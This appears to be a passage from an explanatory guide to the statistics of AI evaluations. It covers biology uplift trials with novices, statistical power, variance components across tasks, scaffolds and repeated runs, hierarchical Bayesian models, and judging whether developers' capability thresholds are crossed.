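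Differences between people can be as large as the effect of the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. On one of its tasks, cell culture, participants with AI had about 1.8 times the odds of success of those without it. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds.

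### What random assignment does

If participants could choose their own group, those who chose the AI group might also be more skilled or more motivated, and a larger trial would only measure the combined effect of AI, skill and motivation more precisely. Random assignment turns such systematic differences into chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned people to groups separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The assignment program took random numbers from a public source at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody running the trial could influence who got the AI.

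The two groups still differed by chance. Twelve people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the internet group. Random assignment would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, but the team compared dozens of characteristics, so one or two such gaps are unsurprising. When very few people succeed, a few unusually able participants in one group can decide the result, and the confidence interval allows for this kind of luck.

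Random assignment doesn't account for what happens afterwards. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them in the main analysis as not having finished, because removing them could have made the groups systematically different. Four members of the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

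Random assignment also does not make volunteers resemble attackers. Most of the participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, working in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

### Four people against five

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

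Hong and colleagues had registered the share of participants who completed all three core tasks as the primary endpoint, the one result that would decide the trial's main question.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 | 5 |
| Share | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Exact 95% interval | 1.4 to 12.8% | 2.2 to 14.7% |

Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

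The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. In percentage points, the interval runs from a decrease of 9.9 to an increase of 6.9.

A one-sided test, which could detect only a benefit, gave a p-value of 0.759. This is not evidence of a benefit or of the absence of one.

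The result is some evidence against large effects. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the AI group would have had a lower completion rate than the internet group in only about 6% of such trials. A fivefold increase is very hard to reconcile with the data. But the trial can't firmly rule out a doubling, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about biological weapons.

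### How many participants a doubling would take

The team had planned for a much larger effect and a much higher success rate. Pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. The actual completion rates were well below these forecasts, mainly because two of the core tasks, molecular cloning and virus production, were harder than expected, although cell culture was easier.

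The chance that a trial detects a true effect is called its power. For 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p1 × (1 - p1) + p2 × (1 - p2)) / (p2 - p1)²

participants, where p1 and p2 are the true success rates without and with AI. The factor 7.84 is 2.8 squared, the same 2.8 as in the formula for comparing two models on a benchmark. For a doubling from 6% to 12%, n is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036, or about 353 per group and 706 in total. That is more than four times the size of the trial.

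| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,313 |
| 3% | 6% | 745 |
| 6% | 12% | 353 |
| 12% | 24% | 157 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |

A one-sided test, like the one in the trial, would need about 280 participants per group for the 6% case. Fisher's exact test would need about a tenth more than this approximation gives.

Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Power was 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These figures may be too high, because with Fisher's exact test, which the team used for the main result, a trial of this size would detect even a full doubling a little under 30% of the time.

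Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects found in significant results. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes out of 77 for a significant result, which is 2.6 times the internet group's rate. If the true effect were to double the success rate, a significant result would therefore usually overstate it.

### Finer measures of progress

When almost everyone in a trial fails, a yes/no outcome discards most of the information. The 144 people who didn't complete the core tasks all count the same, whether they stopped on the first day or just before the end.

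A trial needs far fewer participants to detect an effect if it measures an earlier milestone that about half of them reach. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success takes about 434 participants per group if the starting rate is 6%, but about 133 if it is 50%.

Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task in advance and later divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

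Results at the 21 steps are not independent. The same people are counted at every step, and they must pass the early steps to reach the late ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to last. An increase in the number of people reaching intermediate steps also does not necessarily mean more danger. If AI mainly helps people to begin, many more may get halfway without any more of them finishing.

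The results for individual tasks were similar. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, it would do better on at least four about 19% of the time. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025. That second p-value deserves less weight because it excludes people based on what they did after being assigned to a group. The team also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

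Finer measures also depend on how someone codes them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one step in which participants had to choose the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct ones. But many had requested several options at once, and their notebooks showed that 27 people went on to use an incorrect combination, including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. The original analysis had recorded only whether the right materials were among those requested, which is a much weaker achievement than knowing which ones to use.

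### The later estimate of 1.4

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. In outline:

log odds that a person succeeds at a task = difficulty of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on that task

The last term applies only to the AI group. The model treats the five effects as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also depends on data from the other tasks. It also accounts for some people doing well on several tasks. Versions with a term for individual skill predicted held-out results much better than versions without one.

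The team used this model to estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The interval's upper limit happens to match that of the simple comparison, but this interval is for a single new task, while the earlier one was for completing all three core tasks.

For the core tasks together, the statistical model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas the observed ratio was 0.79. Evidence from the individual tasks therefore reversed the apparent direction of the effect. The reversal may well be right, since nine successes are very little data, but it depends on the assumption that AI affects the tasks in broadly similar ways. Participants' conversations with the AI models give some reason to doubt this assumption, because the models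 gave usable instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in molecular cloning, another core task, where the AI group did slightly worse.

The team devised this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it somewhat less credible. Analysts can choose from several reasonable models, and someone who already knows that the main result is inconclusive may, in good faith, settle on one that gives a clearer answer. An ordinary credible interval doesn't account for the uncertainty this choice adds.

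Hong and colleagues limited the problem by labelling the analysis as post hoc, using a standard test of predictive accuracy to choose among four models, and publishing their code. The four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. By contrast, they settled the analysis of the primary endpoint before learning who was in which group. They made changes before then, such as replacing the planned test with Fisher's and lowering the standard for success on one task, but could not have known which group the changes would favour.

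The interval comes from a post-hoc model of five tasks, which is too weak a basis for the paper's suggestion that the trial excludes average effects above about 2.6 times. The estimate is more useful for designing the next trial, which could preregister the same model as its main analysis.

### Trials in developers' system cards

Developers report their own uplift trials in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. These trials are usually much smaller and have participants write a plan instead of doing laboratory work.

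To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Graded scores carry more information than a pass or fail, but with groups this small, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average person with AI would outscore about nine in ten people without it.

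Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, this time with PhD-level biologists. They had 16 hours to write a procedure for producing a virus, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
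| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

A control group of six people could use only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. The system card's text gives no intervals for the averages and doesn't specify whether participants were randomly assigned to the groups.

The strength of the trial's evidence for an improvement over Opus 4.6 depends on how much individuals varied. If the standard deviation between people was 2 failures, the 95% interval for the difference of 2.3 would run from about 0.5 to 4.1. If it was 3, the interval would run from -0.4 to 5.0 and include zero, which would mean no improvement.

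In the older results, people with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical failures on average than people with the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours, and the groups were small enough that chance could account for the rest of the difference.

Even the best procedure from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. But zero successes among 12 people rule out only a success rate above 22% for similar people, by the same calculation as for zero successes in a set of runs. In a separate trial, ten biologists with Mythos Preview each tried to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and a single plan that was both credible and substantially improved by the model would have counted as notable. If one in ten such biologists could produce a plan like that, 35% of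 groups of ten would include nobody who could.

The number of experts who judge a model's help can be even smaller. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that later model. But it objects that the human evaluations supporting the conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons.

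Small trials can detect large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks and found that those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval of 2.6 to 6.9. Ten of them answered questions from several benchmarks over two months. Collecting many answers from each person doesn't make up for having few people, just as running one task many times doesn't make up for having few tasks.

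The difference from the laboratory trial is probably due more to the type of work than to chance, since the two intervals don't overlap (one ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63) and answering questions requires no manual skill. There is little other evidence from laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with about ten novices. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant.

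### Newer models

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. How much they used the models also varied widely, from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens each, so the result describes access to AI rather than skilled use of it.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, searched participants' conversations with the models for the causes of failure. In the task that required choosing materials, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill.

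The 41% is not an estimate of what better advice would achieve, because the 29 people who got that far may have been more able than the rest. But the reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so repeating the trial with current models could show a larger effect.

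## Separating the evaluator's choices from chance

Unlike a participant in an uplift trial, a model can repeat a task from the same starting state as often as the budget allows, under as many set-ups as the evaluator likes. Evaluators can therefore measure how much of the variation in its results comes from the tasks, how much from the set-up and how much from run-to-run chance.

### Designing the experiment

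Evaluators first hold constant everything they can control and don't want to study, such as software versions, memory limits and the grader. They then deliberately vary the parts of the set-up that might matter, such as the scaffold or the prompt. They repeat each combination of task and set-up at least twice, then estimate how much of the variance each factor explains.

Evaluators should run every task under every set-up, which statisticians call a crossed design. If one scaffold gets the easy tasks and another the hard ones, evaluators can't separate the effect of the scaffold from the difficulty of the tasks. The timing of the runs matters for the same reason. If all the runs with one scaffold are on Monday and all the runs with another are on Tuesday, a slowdown of the company's servers on Tuesday will look like an effect of the scaffold.

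Without repeats, evaluators can't fully separate the effect of a set-up from luck. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks in its best scaffolds and 6 in its worst, but it attempted each task only once in each scaffold, so luck could explain much of the gap. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which is some sign of a real effect. If the scaffolds were equally good, that would happen only about one time in 16.

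### The law of total variance

With a single set-up, the variation has two sources, and the law of total variance states how they combine:

variance of a result = variance between tasks + average variance between runs at the same task

For pass/fail results, the first part is the variance of p, the model's success probability on each task, and the second is the average of p × (1 - p). Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The variance between tasks is 0.4², or 0.16, and the average run-to-run variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If p were 0.5 on every task, the total would still be 0.25, but all of it would come from the runs. If the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, all of it would come from the tasks. The average score is 50% in all three cases, so the evaluator can't tell from it how much of the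 variance comes from the tasks and how much from the runs.

The formula Miller used to compare more runs with more tasks follows from this law. Wang (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

Evaluators can easily overestimate the variance between tasks. Suppose p is 0.5 on every task and the evaluator runs each task five times. The tasks don't differ, but the model will succeed once on some and four times on others, and the observed success rates will have a variance of 0.25/5, or 0.05. The evaluator has to subtract this amount, the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs per task, before attributing any variation to the tasks. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the overestimate, because every task contributes the same error. When Wang compared two models using five answers per question and left out this correction,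 the estimated variance between questions was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

### Several factors at once

Generalizability theory extends the same idea to any number of factors. It comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, where researchers use it to decide how many test items and human raters they need. A facet is any condition of the measurement that could have been different, such as the task, the scaffold, the prompt or the grader. With tasks and set-ups as the facets, each result is a sum:

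result = overall average + effect of the task + effect of the set-up + interaction + run-to-run chance

The interaction is the effect of combining a particular task with a particular set-up, beyond the average effect of each. For instance, a scaffold with a web browser might help a lot on the few tasks that need one and not at all on the others.

The evaluator must also decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if its cases are a sample from a larger set that the conclusion should cover, and fixed if they include every case of interest. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because evaluators usually want conclusions that hold for other items and wordings. It treats the temperature and the model as fixed, because evaluators choose them on purpose.

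### A worked example

Suppose a pilot study of a pass/fail cyber suite gives a variance of 0.06 for tasks, 0.01 for set-ups, 0.03 for their interaction and 0.12 for runs. These add up to 0.22, which fits a model with an average success rate of about 33%, since 0.33 × 0.67 is 0.22. With n tasks, s set-ups and r runs of each combination:

variance of the average = 0.06/n + 0.01/s + 0.03/(n × s) + 0.12/(n × s × r)

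The table compares two designs that use the same 20 tasks. The first runs each task ten times under a single set-up, and the second runs each task once under each of four set-ups.

| Source | Variance of one result | One set-up, 10 runs each (200 runs) | Four set-ups, one run each (80 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Set-ups | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
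| Runs | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.0151 | 0.0074 |
| Standard error of the average | | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The design with 80 runs is more precise than the one with 200 because all 200 runs share the same set-up. Averaging those 200 runs reduces the share of variance due to run-to-run chance from 55% for one result to 4% for the average. But it doesn't reduce the variance due to the choice of set-up, so that share rises from less than 5% to 66%.

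More runs under the same set-up can't remove this variation, because the set-up affects all of them. Even with unlimited runs, the first design would have a standard error of 0.12. If the evaluator instead divided the same 200 runs among ten set-ups, running each task once per set-up, the standard error would be 0.07.

A team that used only one set-up would also be unable to detect the problem, because a single set-up gives no information about how set-ups vary. If it calculated its error bars from the differences between its 20 tasks, it would get a standard error of about 0.07 instead of 0.12. In the applications that Messing studied, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Simulations in the same paper show that adding test items makes the confidence intervals contain the true value less often, because the intervals get narrower while the shift caused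 by the prompt or grader stays the same size.

The calculation changes if the set-up is fixed. A developer may want to know how a model performs in one product it is about to release, and the effect of that product's set-up is then part of what the developer wants to measure. With only that set-up and ten runs per task, 0.07 is the correct standard error. Under the four-set-up design, only 20 of the 80 runs use the product's set-up, and the standard error for that set-up is 0.10.

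The 80-run design also couldn't have produced the four components in the first place. With one run of each combination, the interaction and the run-to-run variance can't be separated. A pilot with two runs of each combination, or 160 in all, makes this possible. The evaluator works outwards by subtraction, as in the correction for five runs per task:

- The run-to-run variance is the average variance between runs of the same combination.
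- The interaction is the variance left among the combinations' average scores after removing the effects of task and set-up, minus the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs.
- The variance between set-ups is the variance of their average scores, minus the share of the interaction and run-to-run variance that those averages still contain. The same goes for tasks.

### When the evaluator wants the best set-up

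An attacker won't choose a set-up at random, so an evaluator looking for danger usually cares more about the best set-up than the average one. In the example, the standard deviation across set-ups is 0.1 (the square root of 0.01), or 10 percentage points. If the set-ups' effects follow a bell curve, the best of four will on average be about 10 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 15. A model that averages 33% would then succeed about 43% of the time with the best of four. The average therefore understates what this attacker could achieve, even if the evaluator measures it precisely.

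Repeated runs are more useful when evaluators compare set-ups on the same tasks, because the difficulty that the set-ups share cancels out and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs. With one run per task, the difference between two set-ups has a standard error of 0.12, almost as large as the typical difference of 0.14. With ten runs per task, the standard error falls to 0.065.

Running each task more times helps the evaluator pick a better set-up and reduces how much luck inflates its score. With one run per task, the top-scoring set-up will really be about 8 points better than average, and luck will add about 6 points to its score. With ten runs per task, it will really be about 9 points better, and luck will add only 2, but the evaluation will take 800 runs instead of 80.

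An attacker with one particular target can do even better by choosing the set-up that suits it. On a single task, the variance between set-ups is the sum of the variances from their general effect (0.01) and the interaction (0.03), which gives a standard deviation of 0.2. If the attacker could try four set-ups and find the best one for each task, the average success rate would rise from 33% to roughly 53%. Most of this increase comes from the interaction, which is noise in an estimate of average performance.

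### How much variance comes from the runs

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind. An agent had to find and operate a published scientific model, such as one that predicts how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied how much the agent was told about the scientific model, whether it wrote out its reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, the time limit, and the size of the language model. This gave 432 configurations, and they ran each one five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

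In pooled data from three of the tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt. The share was about 61% when all completed runs were included.

Both figures leave out one kind of chance, because a run that didn't finish in time got no score. On the RNA task, 38% of runs didn't finish, and 72% of the configurations finished in some runs but not in others. The figures also depend on how widely the researchers varied the configurations, which ranged from no guidance to a full recipe for the task. If they had compared only similar prompts, the choice of configuration would have explained less of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs would have explained more. The 54% is therefore good evidence that a single run of an agent is unreliable, but evaluators can't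 apply the figure to a cyber range.

The five settings varied widely in their effects. Giving the agent more information moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between repeated runs, while asking it to check its work moved the score by about 0.1 standard deviations. The settings also interacted. With the largest language model, more time raised the share of runs that finished and the quality of the results. With the two smaller models, more runs finished but the average score fell, perhaps because the extra time let the agent complete an approach that could not work. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit became the most important setting. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a time limit will have the same effect on different models.

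A source of much of the variance in single results may hardly affect an average, as in the worked example. Messing had several language models judge whether chatbots' answers to 36 prompts were safe. Repeating the same judgement contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating, while the choice of judge and its interactions with the answers and the prompts contributed 73%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the usual design. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Judges matter less when a program checks the answer, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differences between the questions were the main source of variance.

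### Comparing two models on the same questions

Repeated runs matter more when an evaluation compares two models. Wang analysed millions of answers from many benchmarks, comparing every pair of models question by question, and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice the one from data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut that comparison's overall standard error to about a quarter.

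The apparent conflict with METR's results for GPT-5, where the tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the variance, arises because METR's figure concerns the score of one model. When two similar models attempt the same tasks, most of the variance between tasks cancels out of the comparison, but the run-to-run variance doesn't, because it is independent for each model.

HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of about 12 percentage points between two models' scores to reach statistical significance. Comparing scores problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers to each problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

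Lowering the temperature may make repeated runs agree more closely without making the comparison any more certain. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise (variation between runs) was larger than data noise (variation between questions) at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. At a low temperature, a model repeats the same answer to a question more often, whether right or wrong, so some of the variation between runs becomes variation between questions. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, so the pattern may differ in tests where a grader scores long written answers.

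### Ranking models across scaffolds

Researchers who rank models often summarise the components in one number, the generalizability coefficient:

G = (variance between models) / (variance between models + variance of the error in comparing them)

The generalizability coefficient runs from 0, when the ranking is pure noise, to 1, when another sample of tasks and scaffolds would give the same ranking. Its error term includes only variation that can change the order of the models. It excludes a task's general difficulty, which lowers every model's score, but includes interactions between models and scaffolds, which favour some models over others.

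This interaction limits G even with unlimited tasks and runs. Suppose the variance between models is 0.02, the variance from the interaction between models and scaffolds is also 0.02, and the evaluators use two scaffolds. The error variance is then at least 0.02/2, or 0.01, so G can't exceed 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. Testing the models in eight scaffolds would raise the limit to about 0.89.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated such components from about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. The reliability of the rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, whatever their scaffold. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On OnlineMind2Web, the web-browsing test where the ranking of models varied most between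 scaffolds, the increase would have been only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This helps in ranking models on general computer work but much less in testing for one dangerous skill, because a model's results on web browsing and customer service are weak evidence of whether it can attack a network.

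A ranking may also be good even when the scores behind it mean little by themselves. If a better scaffold raises every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but several models may now score above a level that a developer considers dangerous. The study found that the scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

The analysis is less useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds and few systems had attempted the same task more than once. The researchers therefore couldn't separate run-to-run variation from cases where one model did unusually well on one task in one scaffold.

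### Estimates from a few models or set-ups

The precision of an estimated variance component depends on how many examples of that factor the evaluator has. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports scores for 60,112 responses from six models, run alone and in three scaffolds, on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These benchmarks measure behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, but the statistical problem is the same.

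The generalizability coefficient for ranking the models by overall safety was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be useless or very good. The interval is so wide because only five models had complete results. The 60,000 responses provide precise measurements of each of those five models but little information about how much models differ in general.

If five values come from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from about a third of the estimate to about eight times it. The coefficient also varied widely under reasonable changes to the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0 before Gringras excluded faulty data.

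This limit also applies to the worked example. If the variance of 0.01 between set-ups was estimated from four set-ups, the true variance could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.14, even with no other source of noise. The standard error of the ten-run design would then be between 0.09 and 0.38. With 20 set-ups, the range for the variance would be about 0.006 to 0.021. Evaluators rarely have 20 good scaffolds, but they can write 20 versions of a prompt fairly easily.

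A small variance component can also hide large effects in particular cases. In Gringras's results, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 1 percentage point, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points. But on the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Such opposite effects largely cancel in an average, so an evaluator who saw only the 0.5% might wrongly decide that testing one scaffold was enough.

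### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Real evaluations seldom have the same number of runs for every task and set-up, and subtracting variances works badly when the data are uneven or sparse. It can even give a negative variance. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the components together and gives a range of plausible values for each. AISI's version is a framework and software package called HiBayES, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 results per group. In outline:

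log odds of success = overall level + effect of the task + effect of the set-up

Hong and colleagues used the same kind of model to combine the five tasks in their laboratory trial. The model estimates how widely the effects of the tasks vary, and it can do the same for set-ups and interactions.

Partial pooling uses a model's results on each task to help estimate its success probability on the others. Suppose a model fails all five runs at one task, while its success probabilities on similar tasks average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The five failures alone give an estimate of 0%, but pooling raises it to about 20%. The pooled estimate is more sensible because a model that often solves similar tasks has probably been unlucky on this one.

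Pooling can also understate a dangerous capability. Suppose a model's success rates on similar tasks average 2%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and it succeeds in one of five runs at another task. Pooling lowers the estimate for that task from 20% to about 8%. This correction is appropriate if the success was a fluke, but the estimate will be too low if the model has an unusual skill that only this task requires. Evaluators who pool results when testing for dangerous capabilities should therefore also report the raw counts.

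Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the questions gives 78%, because there are far more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is also correct, but it gives coding and reasoning equal weight, so it lies midway between the two scores.

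The example also shows how much the estimates can depend on the assumptions. The researchers assumed in advance that the standard deviation between the two subjects was probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the results were about 1.8 apart. With thousands of answers, the data outweighed this assumption. With ten runs per subject, the estimates would have stayed much closer together than they should have been. The paper recommends checking what an assumption implies before fitting the model. Evaluators with little data could also try several assumptions and report whether the conclusion changes.

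Another example used GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, with ten runs per task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a web summary of the paper, success rates on the tasks clustered at 0% and 100%. A statistical model that allowed for this extra spread between tasks fitted the data better than one that didn't. The better-fitting model also showed that more reasoning effort helped some of the four AI models tested.

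One of the paper's rules treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This can mislead when one model has few runs. Suppose one model succeeds in 300 of 1,000 runs and another in 3 of 10. The first interval, about 27% to 33%, lies well inside the second, about 11% to 60%. The second model could be twice as good as the first, but 10 runs are too few to show it. To claim that two models are equivalent, evaluators should decide the largest difference they would ignore, then check that the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

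### Tasks and set-ups outside the sample

The methods in this section all describe variation among the tasks, prompts and scaffolds that the evaluator included, or among others like them, so they cannot account for a different kind of set-up.

The fourth task in the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues consisted of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The specialist astronomy model was worse at them than the agent's own language model, but the agents used it in 99.8% of their runs and scored 69% on average. The language model scored 97% when the researchers asked it the questions directly. An evaluator who had only the 2,160 agent runs could have divided their variance into components very precisely and still missed that the language model did better alone, because all 432 configurations put the model inside the same kind of agent.

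A factor can also look unimportant because the evaluator tried only weak versions of it. Asking the agents to check their work had the smallest effect of the five settings, but giving two of the language models a tool that scored the current answer improved the results on every task. Attackers have something like that tool if they can tell when an attempt has worked.

If evaluators overlook a factor, they attribute its effect to whichever listed factor changes along with it. Gringras first attributed the 7.3-point drop to the scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model. A follow-up found that the scaffold usually left out the multiple-choice options. On some benchmarks, removing the options changes the score by up to 20 points even without a scaffold.

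In a side test of commercial agent software, two products seemed to differ by 48 points. The scoring program searched each reply for the letter of the chosen answer, and when a reply began with a phrase such as "I can determine", it recorded the answer as "I". One product encouraged long replies and the other single letters, so the error affected almost only the first product's score. Gringras found the error by reading the models' replies, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. A variance decomposition would have attributed all 48 points to the choice of product, and repeating the runs would have reproduced the false gap.

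## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

Developers define capability thresholds in words, so they have to decide which test results count as crossing them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological capability if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI sets an indicative threshold on each of several proxy tests and then makes an overall judgement.

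OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for a model that the company released in September 2026.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

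Astra scored above three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI has therefore taken the precaution of treating it as High, but says laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

The result on the tacit-knowledge test depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted as correct another 16 that it had refused or only partly answered. Astra would also have been above the threshold under the less generous assumption that it would do as well on those 16 as on the other 44, which gives a score of 86%.

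The thresholds are themselves estimates. On TroubleshootingBench, the threshold is the score of the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 12. Even if those 12 were a random sample of experts, there is a 7% chance that they would all fall below the true 80th percentile, making the threshold too low. The model's score is also uncertain. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the 95% interval for Astra's adjusted score is roughly 36% to 55%, which just includes the 54% threshold.

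### The costs of misses and false alarms

A developer has to weigh the harm from a miss against the unnecessary restrictions from a false alarm. It should restrict the model when

(probability of danger) × (cost of a miss) > (1 - probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability of danger that justifies restrictions:

(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

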